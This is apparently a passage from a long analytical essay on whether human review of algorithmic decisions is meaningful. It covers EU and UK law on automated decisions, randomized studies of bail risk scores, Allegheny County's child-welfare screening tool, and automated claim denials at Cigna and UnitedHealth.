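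Together these articles cover much of what makes an override usable, but neither sets a minimum time for a review. A bank could therefore appoint a well-trained employee with full authority and then send her more files than she can read. "Support" might be read to include enough time, but a regulator or court would have to say so. The articles also leave it to the deployer to decide what consequences a reviewer faces for disagreeing with the score.

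The AI Act defines a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If SCHUFA runs the software and the bank receives only a number, SCHUFA might be both provider and deployer, and the overseer required by Article 26 would then work at SCHUFA rather than at the bank making the loan. A court might instead find that the bank uses the system and is therefore a deployer. The CJEU faced much the same division of roles in OQ's case, and the AI Act does not clearly resolve it.

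The four tests can be compared on a single event, in which a bank employee sees a low score, looks at the file for two minutes and refuses the loan.

| Test | What would matter about the refusal |
|---|---|
| CJEU in the SCHUFA case | How often low scores lead this bank to refuse |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal | What the employee knew and whether she heard the customer |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Whether her involvement was meaningful, given how far the score produced the refusal |
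| EU AI Act | Whether she had the training, authority and tools to disagree |

Only the AI Act requires the companies to prepare before a refusal happens, and its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted changes to the act on 29 June 2026. The changes moved these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them, and customers are unlikely to question a system they do not know about. The agreement behind the changes also gave this paragraph a fixed starting date, according to Digital Policy Alert.

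### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions may change too. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law listed in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The existing Article 22 begins with a person's right not to be subject to a fully automated decision. The Commission proposed that it instead begin by allowing companies to make such decisions, but only in the three situations where Article 22 already permits them.

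AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that this would abandon the general prohibition and make automated decisions easier. Since the three exceptions would remain, the new opening might change less than it appears to. The bigger practical change was to the contract exception. At present a customer can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a loan contract if a bank employee could have made the decision. The Commission's wording would have defeated that argument, because automation could count as necessary even if a human could make the decision.

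In *Drucksache 34/26 (Beschluss)* (2026), the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, attached great importance to keeping human oversight of automated decisions about contracts. The member states then moved back towards the existing text. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed a first compromise that appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), an April lobbying letter in the German parliament's register, complained that a second compromise was practically the same as current law and so missed the chance to put fully automated decisions on a secure footing.

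The next draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, restored the wording about a person's right. But its explanatory recital appears to still say that a company is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could make it. A lender could use that sentence to argue for a broad reading of "necessary". The lender would also have to use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, though the lobbyists had already worried that a similar condition might bring human decision-making back into the comparison.

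The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the main changes to the GDPR and mentions none to Article 22. That fits the direction of the spring drafts, though a summary can leave out a change to a single sentence. Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has adopted its own position, which is expected in February according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The existing Article 22 applies until both institutions agree on a text.

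The SCHUFA ruling would probably survive under either the Commission's or the Council's version, because it depends on how the CJEU interpreted "decision" and "solely", and both versions keep those words. A contract exception that is easier to meet would still help SCHUFA and the banks, because a score could then count as an automated decision and still be lawful.

### Doubts about relying on a human

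Article 22 and the AI Act both assume that a person who takes part in a decision can improve it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan tested that assumption against research on how people use algorithms. He examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that an official must keep discretion, and some required the official's contribution to be meaningful.

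Green found that people mostly could not do what these policies expected of them. They struggled to judge when an algorithm was wrong, and they overrode both correct and incorrect advice. Training and explanations did not reliably help. Requiring "meaningful" involvement therefore had the same problem as requiring any involvement, because nobody had shown how to make it work.

His second criticism, which is more serious for lawmakers, is that a requirement for human oversight can make a poor algorithm seem acceptable, since everyone assumes that the overseer will catch the errors. The agency can then adopt a tool it should have rejected. The law thus helps create Elish's moral crumple zone, because both the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

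Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before an agency used an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight worked. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence. For a bank, an equivalent rule might require a trial in which some loan officers saw the score and others did not. The results would also show whether the bank drew strongly on the score. The CJEU had to rely on a German court's description for this.

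The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how the EU's institutions handle personal data, reached a similar view in a 2025 briefing on human oversight. It described common mistaken assumptions and warned against treating the presence of a person as a safeguard in itself. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A regulator could examine thousands of a lender's decisions together and find a faulty rule that no single customer could detect.

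Green wrote about governments, but his evidence applies most directly to people who check a steady stream of algorithmic recommendations, including many bank employees and insurance reviewers who spend seconds on a claim. His evidence is a less complete argument against letting customers contest decisions.

### The case for keeping the rules

A customer who contests a refusal may know something that a routine overseer doesn't, such as that she paid the bill or that the debt belongs to someone with the same name. This gives the reviewer a specific error to look for and a source of information other than the score. The customer also has a stronger reason to pursue the error than an employee with many other files to review.

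The GDPR also makes a company answerable for the decision by requiring it to be able to demonstrate compliance, which is why Uber's failure to describe its reviewers' qualifications counted against it. The subpostmasters were in the opposite position for years, having to explain what had happened even though they had the least information. A court can judge whether human involvement was real only if the law makes that involvement relevant.

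Repealing Article 22 because human review often fails would also remove the information rights attached to it. The Austrian customer could benefit from her case regardless of a bank employee's judgement, because the law classified the assessment as automated and the agency had to explain it. Green's proposal is therefore compatible with the right to contest. A regulator could require evidence before a lender used a score, and customers could still challenge errors the evidence had missed.

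Contesting a decision is slow, however. OQ waited more than five years from her complaint to the CJEU's answer, and the Austrian court waited three years for a reply about a €10 phone contract. Few people will pursue a case for that long, and someone who needs a loan this month will have borrowed elsewhere or gone without long before a judge sees the case. Banks and agencies could offer a much faster remedy if the bank paused a refusal while the agency checked a disputed entry, but neither can do this alone.

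## Judges and risk scores: measuring how far a tool moves a decision

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU could not tell how many refusals the credit score had caused. Researchers in the United States have come closer to measuring a score's effect on decisions, because several courts and agencies introduced risk scores in ways that let researchers compare decisions made with and without them.

One of these places was Dane County, Wisconsin, where court commissioner Brian Asmus had to decide whether a defendant with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date should have to pay money before leaving jail. The Associated Press (2019) reported that he thought it was a close call and told the court, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." A signature bond is a promise to return to court that requires no payment, and the Public Safety Assessment is a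 risk score. Asmus's remark suggests that the score tipped the decision, but he might have ordered the same bond without it, and he may not know whether he would have.

### Ninety agreements in a hundred cases

Suppose two judges each decide 100 cases with a risk score in front of them, and each has a 90 percent agreement rate with its recommendations. Judge A would have decided every case the same way without the score, but Judge B followed the recommendation whatever it was in the 90 cases where they agreed, and would have decided 35 of them differently on his own.

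Let D be the decision in a case, with 1 for detention and 0 for release. D(1) is the decision the judge would make after seeing the score, and D(0) is the decision the same judge would make in the same case without seeing it. The score's influence is P(D(1) ≠ D(0)), the probability that the two decisions differ. It is zero for Judge A and 35 percent for Judge B.

This measures the effect of showing the score rather than hiding it. Changing what the score recommends is a different intervention and can have a larger effect. If the score had recommended the opposite in Judge B's 90 cases, he would have changed all 90 decisions.

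Nobody can observe both D(1) and D(0) in one case, because a judge who has seen the score can't decide as if they hadn't. Researchers can instead show the score in a random half of cases and compare the two halves. This measures the change in the average decision, which may be much smaller than the influence. Suppose a judge would detain 40 of 100 defendants without a score, and the score turns 10 of those detentions into releases and 10 releases into detentions. The detention rate stays at 40 percent, but the score has changed 20 of the 100 decisions, so its influence is 20 percent.

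Let *a* be the share of cases that the score turns from release to detention, and *b* the share that it turns from detention to release. The detention rate changes by *a* − *b*, while influence is *a* + *b*. Since neither share can be negative, influence is at least as large as the change in the detention rate, and the two are equal only if all the changes go in one direction.

The agreement rate becomes useful again when there is a comparison group. A decision can start or stop matching the recommendation only if the decision changes, so any rise in agreement when judges see the score is another lower bound on the score's influence. It is often a better one, because a judge who follows the score towards release in one case and detention in another raises the agreement rate both times.

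### The Dane County trial

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk that they will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a risk of violent crime. A formula that accounts for local circumstances then turns these ratings into a recommendation, which in Dane County was either a signature bond or cash bail.

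In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only when the case number was even. Prosecutors could not influence the numbering, so the assignment was close to random. Staff calculated the scores in every case, so the researchers know the recommendation even where the judge did not see it. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard more from the lawyers.

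The main results come from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of each defendant's first arrest during the study period. The percentages below are calculated from the counts for 1,891 cases in the paper's 2024 version.

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
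| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the score recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Judge set cash bail when the score recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

Judges who saw the score agreed with its recommendation more often, by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the best estimate is that the score changed at least one decision in 18. They became more lenient when it recommended a signature bond and harsher when it recommended cash bail. These effects almost cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail barely moved, and looking at that rate alone would miss the score's influence.

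If the score never moved a judge away from its recommendation, its influence was about 5.6 percent. That assumption is plausible, but the counts don't prove it. On their own, the counts are compatible with influence as high as about 50 percent, which would mean that judges who saw the score set cash bail for almost entirely different people than they would have without it. Nothing suggests that this happened, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how judges behave or more detail about the cases.

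Judges who had not seen the score matched it almost as often as those who had, so the 75.5 percent agreement rate alone does not show that judges relied heavily on the score.

Imai and colleagues found hints that the score's effects on women and men also offset each other. By their counts, when judges saw the score, the share of women who received a signature bond rose from 79 to 84 percent, and the share of men who received one fell from 74 to 72 percent. They treat these differences as suggestive because the groups were small.

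### Did the decisions get better?

A judge can make a mistake by releasing someone on a signature bond who then commits a crime, or by demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Researchers can count only the first kind of mistake, because nobody knows what defendants given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

Randomisation gets around this because the share of defendants who would behave well on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups. Each of these defendants gets either a signature bond or an unnecessary demand for bail. So if one group has more well-behaved defendants on signature bonds, it must have correspondingly fewer unnecessary demands. When the researchers subtract one group's results from the other's, the unknown share cancels out.

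In the 2020 data, judges ordered 705 signature bonds in the group with the score and 705 in the group without it. Without the score, 211 of these defendants committed a new offence and 494 did not. With the score, 202 did and 503 did not. That implies nine fewer harmful releases and nine fewer unnecessary demands for bail, which lowers the error rate by slightly under 2 percentage points. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and mistakes rose slightly for missed court dates and violent crime. With updated data on outcomes, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often judges were wrong.

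They also estimated that simply applying the PSA's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. Whether that makes the judges better depends on how someone weighs unnecessary bail against a release that ends in a missed court date or violence. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the judges if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as such a release. For violent crime, it favours them even if unnecessary bail is only 0.35 times as bad.

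These results cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. The Harvard lab that ran the trial has since completed a final report, which *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises for the county.

The analysis also assumes that seeing the score in one case does not affect the next. A judge who reads the printout in half of all cases might learn which factors count most in the PSA and start judging the other half the same way. The two groups of cases would then look more alike, and the trial would understate the score's influence. How judges respond may also depend on the conditions of the trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the score to different degrees, and examines how much the estimated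 effect would change as a result.

In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would stop randomizing and print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. Much of the evidence on outcomes did not exist yet, because the researchers planned to follow defendants for two years after their cases entered the trial. The change also removed the comparison group, so the county could still count how often judges agreed with the PSA but could no longer tell how often they would have agreed without seeing it. Omitting the printout from a small random share of files would have preserved that information.

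A sister trial in four Utah counties shows that similar amounts of influence can affect the averages very differently. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA. Without the score, they set cash bail in 52.7 percent of all cases although the PSA would have recommended release without it, compared with 46.1 percent with the score. Agreement with the PSA rose by about 6 percentage points, almost the same as in Dane County. But because most of the change was towards leniency, the share of defendants released without cash bail also rose, from about 18 to 24 percent.

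### Kentucky: adding a recommendation to a prediction

A risk tool can give a judge a prediction of what a defendant will do, a recommendation for how to respond, or both. Someone has to choose the level of risk at which the recommendation changes. In most places judges started receiving predictions and recommendations at the same time, so researchers could not separate their effects, but in Kentucky judges started receiving them at different times.

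Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions there from March 2011 to June 2013. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer would phone a judge, describe the case and sometimes mention whether the defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. The level came from a checklist that gave each defendant up to 24 points. On 8 June 2011, a new state law left the checklist unchanged but began recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who scored below 14 points. High-risk defendants got no recommendation. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

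Before the law, judges released about 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards the figure rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Some of the increase might have come from the predictions, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional.

To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff. Defendants with 13 points posed almost the same risk as those with 14, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. After the law took effect, being just below the cutoff raised the chance of release without money bail by 12.7 percentage points. Part of that gap had other causes, since judges were told that one group was "moderate" risk and the other "high", and defendants with 14 points were more likely to have a past felony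 conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves an increase of 6.2 percentage points from the recommendation, on top of a base rate of 16 percent. After allowing for judges who had not previously used the risk levels, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased releases without money bail by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cutoff.

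Most of these judges already knew the risk level, so the recommendation told them little more about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that it reduced the blame they would face from the public if someone they released committed a crime, because they could point to the legislature that wrote the recommendation. Consistent with this, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon after it. But some Kentucky judges may also have followed the recommendation because they felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was easier than giving a reason to disagree.

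Even with the law in force, judges released only about half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The Kentucky recommendation therefore had a fairly low agreement rate despite its considerable influence. The Dane County score had a higher agreement rate but apparently less influence, so an agency that looked for rubber-stamping by agreement rate alone would have investigated Dane County instead of Kentucky.

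The legislature's choice to set the line at 14 points was important. About 90 percent of defendants fell below it, but judges had been releasing only about a third without money bail. According to Albright, a line at 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing. The same predictions could have supported either line. The Minneapolis Fed, where Albright works, gives a similar example from lending, in which an algorithm predicts whether an applicant will default and the firm recommends refusing everyone below a threshold.

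An earlier brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms built around risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. These findings don't necessarily contradict Albright's, because a recommendation can change the terms of bail without changing who stays in jail, for instance when a defendant would have paid the money anyway. Albright's most precise estimate also applies only to defendants near the cutoff, and she had less than three months of data from before the law.

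### Allegheny County: when the score was wrong

Neither study shows how people respond when a tool malfunctions. Deliberately giving child protection workers false scores would be unethical, but a technical fault gave false scores to workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, software gave them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in". With a supervisor's approval, a worker could still decide against an investigation.

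De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017. After the tool arrived in August 2016, workers still sent about 45 percent of reports for investigation, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it could. But they chose different reports. The share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent among reports with risk high enough to count as mandatory, and fell among lower-risk reports. The total was flat for much the same reason as in Dane County. This evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial because something else could have changed when the tool arrived, though the researchers found no sign of new policies or different kinds of calls.

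The fault made some database searches wrongly return zeros, so some scores came out too high and others too low. The researchers later recalculated them. Of all the reports that the software marked for mandatory investigation, workers sent 66 percent to be investigated. Of those it marked by mistake, they sent 57 percent and overrode the other 43 percent, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. The 57 percent does not measure the tool's influence either, because some of those reports would have led to an investigation without it.

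Workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The investigations suggest that they chose well, since social workers offered services to more than half of the families with an underestimated score, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range.

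Unlike the caseworker in the Dutch example, these workers had information besides the score. They heard the call themselves and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even when the software had read them as zeros. They had also done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who learned the job with the tool would have caught as many errors.

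A "wrong" score here is one the software miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can also be badly wrong about a family, perhaps because county records contain no sign of the danger. The software fault doesn't show how often workers notice this second kind of error.

### When more overriding makes things worse

The Allegheny workers helped because they overrode false alarms more often than correct warnings. Simply overriding more often would not have had the same benefit, as the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows. Participants received AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time, and they overrode it in 30.5 percent of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8 percent of trials and wrong advice in only 9.7 percent. Even if every rejection of wrong advice led to the right answer, they would have been right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent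 if they had accepted all the advice.

They had some ability to spot errors, since they rejected 39 percent of the wrong advice and only 28 percent of the correct advice. But they would have been more accurate if they had followed all of it. The advice was right three times as often as it was wrong, so rejecting an extra 1 percent of the correct advice cancelled out the benefit of rejecting an extra 3 percent of the wrong advice.

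The experiment also compared several interfaces. With one, participants caught 43.8 percent of the wrong advice and accepted 67.8 percent of the correct advice. With another, they caught only 35.4 percent of the wrong advice but accepted 77.4 percent of the correct advice. A manager who counted caught errors would choose the first interface. But by the same calculation as before, its users were right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for users of the second. The first would do better if the AI were right less than about 47 percent of the time and people behaved the same way. An organisation therefore needs to know how accurate the tool is to tell whether its staff override it too much or too little. Richer interfaces changed how often participants followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

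Judges also differ in how well they override an algorithm, which an average doesn't show. In one set of American bail decisions, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked.

Experiments with language models have shown the same difficulty. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes one in which explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, right or wrong. Citing sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers. In another, 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images with a model's help. The researchers tried showing a permanent warning, highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high, and giving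 advice that only implied the answer. Each made people less likely to accept wrong advice in at least some versions of the test. But these measures generally did not make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad, and some participants became more confident after choosing badly.

Other results are more encouraging. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports conflicting research on explanations, but cites several studies in which telling people how uncertain a model was helped them identify unreliable advice. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that people also rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile, and that questions prompting them to reason about an answer can help them notice flawed claims. It also warns that people's reliance can change while their reported trust stays the same, so asking staff whether they trust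 a tool is a poor substitute for measuring how they use it.

Researchers can also measure influence more directly in a laboratory than in a court. They can ask participants for an answer, show them the advice and see whether they change their minds, which comes close to observing D(0) and D(1) in the same case. But people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to follow the advice than people who see it from the start. Participants in online studies also have much less at stake than a judge or a hotline worker.

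The researchers in these experiments know the right answers, so they can easily sort overrides into good and bad. Bail decisions are harder to classify. Imai and colleagues point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge sets no cash bail, but not whether bail would change it. Some high-risk defendants would offend either way, and bail could even make others more likely to offend. A judge who overrides the score and releases one of them without cash bail may have made a good decision, even if the defendant is arrested again as predicted.

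## Health insurance claims: when review takes seconds

The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many of the software's mistakes because they had heard the calls and could read the families' records. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused claims without opening the patient's file, according to a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The reporters relied on internal company documents and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

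One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. In the autumn of 2021 he had a blood test because of persistent bone pain, and it confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, writing that the test was not "medically necessary." The letter carried a medical director's signature. This director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

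### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Cigna called its system PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company listed the conditions for which it considered each test or treatment acceptable. Software checked the diagnosis on each claim against this list and marked the claim for denial if they did not match. Medical directors then signed these denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The medical directors were the operators, and Cigna was both deployer and supplier.

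Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Very few of those claims could have been reviewed carefully, because spending two minutes on just one in every hundred would have used up all 100 hours.

A few medical directors did most of the work. One denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. Another denied more than 80,000, and a third more than 63,000. Each month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report any penalty for being slow, but a doctor who stopped to read files would have fallen behind on the scorecard.

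Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A nurse usually screens the claim first. Former executives estimated that processing a denial cost a few hundred dollars, so it made sense to pay for a cheap test rather than deny the claim. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team behind PxDx, said the system changed that calculation because no doctor or nurse reviewed its cases.

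A 2014 proposal to add a test to Cigna's PxDx list shows where the decisions were made. The test examines the autonomic nervous system and can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. Cigna was then paying for every one without looking at the patient's file. Officials estimated that if the test were on the list, the company would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, although officials had acknowledged in their presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience".

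Nobody was reading the files before the change, and according to former employees, nobody read them afterwards either. For conditions missing from the list, the default changed from paying claims to denying them. The saving works out at about $135 per denied claim, which is less than an ordinary review costs. If those figures are right, the policy made financial sense only as long as doctors did not review each case. The people who approved the list had in effect decided thousands of claims a year in advance, and the batches were too large for doctors to reconsider those decisions.

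### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to explain further. It added that the reviews took place after patients had received the service and so did not deny anyone care.

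The first point may be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Cigna can use the same list to approve claims that match and deny those that don't, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims got each result. However many PxDx approved, the documents show over 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had not worked on PxDx, doubted that its purpose was to speed up payment, since Cigna had been paying these claims before. The point about timing is stronger, because Van Terheyden had already had his blood test and so risked $350 rather than his treatment. Still, a patient who receives such a bill may hesitate to have the next test.

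Muney argued that the list picked out unnecessary or even harmful care, which Cigna had a right to refuse, and that individual review would require many more doctors. He was right about the staffing. At ten minutes a claim, 300,000 reviews would take 50,000 hours, or about 145 doctors working full time for two months. A doctor's review is useful only when the list is wrong, which can happen because no list can cover every patient's circumstances. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims sent for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

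### UnitedHealth's forecast

Muney said his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. The company did not directly say whether it uses one. The lawsuit against its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, concerns a different tool and patients who are still receiving care.

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. After a hospital stay, such a plan may pay for a skilled nursing facility, but only while the patient needs daily skilled care that is practical to provide only there. A subsidiary, naviHealth, reviews these stays. UnitedHealth renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's). The subsidiary's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past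 patients to forecast, among other things, how long the patient will stay.

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and others later joined them. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover, regardless of what the patient's physician recommended, and that employees had to follow its forecasts or risk being fired. Journalists have also reported that staff had a target for keeping patients' stays close to the forecasts. No court has yet found that any of this happened.

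UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest answer in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Some 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, work with patients and facilities. They can approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who examine the patient's clinical information and decide under Medicare's criteria. The company says the medical directors do not rely on nH Predict. The coordinators use it to plan for the patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home, and to help set dates for reviewing whether the stay should continue.

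Both sides accept that the forecast exists and that coordinators see it, but they disagree about whether it determines refusals. The only outside evidence in the court papers comes from a US Senate investigation. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) describes it, UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time as its software arrived, so new reviewers applying stricter standards could have produced the same increase without the forecast.

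### The date of the review

Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, the forecast could affect who loses coverage. Suppose two patients are recovering at the same pace, and nH Predict forecasts a stay of 14 days for one and 21 for the other. If their coordinators schedule the decisive reviews around those dates, the first patient's coverage comes into question a week earlier. The medical director who then refuses to extend the stay may judge the case carefully and may never have seen the forecast, but the forecast helped determine which patient's case came up that day.

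This effect may be small. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, and federal rules require periodic assessments anyway. A target for staying close to the forecast would make the effect much larger. Coordinators cannot refuse care, but they choose which cases to refer to someone who can, and a coordinator whose patients were exceeding the forecast would have a reason to refer them. The manager who set the target would then hold most of the control, even though a doctor signed every refusal.

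In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The company also had to produce records from its internal AI Review Board and documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The court did not require the source code, the data or the medical guidelines behind the tool. The personnel documents are probably more useful than the code for finding out who controlled the refusals, because the code could show how nH Predict arrived at 14 days but not what happened to a coordinator whose patient stayed for 20.

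The court case is narrower than the public argument because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how these plans make coverage decisions. Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims for that reason in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's insurance documents said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made the decisions, and the court can compare that promise with what the company did without ruling on anyone's medical needs. Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that they are. It also leaves open whether a doctor's signature would fulfil the promise if the doctor had not exercised any judgement, which is much the same question that Uber's symbolic reviewers raised in Amsterdam.

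The opinion, citing a July 2024 brief, records that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict". The company presumably meant any use in refusing coverage, since its 2026 filing describes in some detail how the coordinators use the tool.

The case has not reached trial. The plaintiffs still have to persuade the court to let them represent, as a class, everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth has refused because of nH Predict since November 2019. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) proposes, as one measure of the harm, the amount customers overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised human review. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed it to add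 that defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

### Few patients appeal

Patients can appeal a refusal, as Van Terheyden did. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because Van Terheyden's records did not show a previous vitamin D deficiency, which the test was meant to detect. Van Terheyden then asked for an external review. In June 2022, seven months after the test, a doctor outside Cigna found that the test had been justified, and Cigna paid.

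Few people would put in that much effort for $350. In an internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that forecast held, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand without anyone having opened the file. Howrigon said the financial logic was to deny everything and see which claims came back.

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that over 90 percent of the company's denials are reversed on appeal, as are over 80 percent of its refusals to authorise care in advance. These percentages are shares of the denials that patients challenged, not error rates for all denials. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 50 of them, as Cigna expected, and 45 of those appeals succeed, as the plaintiffs allege of UnitedHealth. The reversal rate is 90 percent, but 955 denials remain in force. The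 insurer was wrong in 4.5 percent of cases if all 950 unchallenged denials were correct, and in 99.5 percent if all of them were mistaken. The appeals cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. An appeal may also succeed because the patient's doctor has sent in new records.

An insurer could narrow that range by having independent doctors review a random sample of the unchallenged denials. Cigna's payment to van Terheyden settled his bill, but ProPublica does not report that it led to any change to the list.

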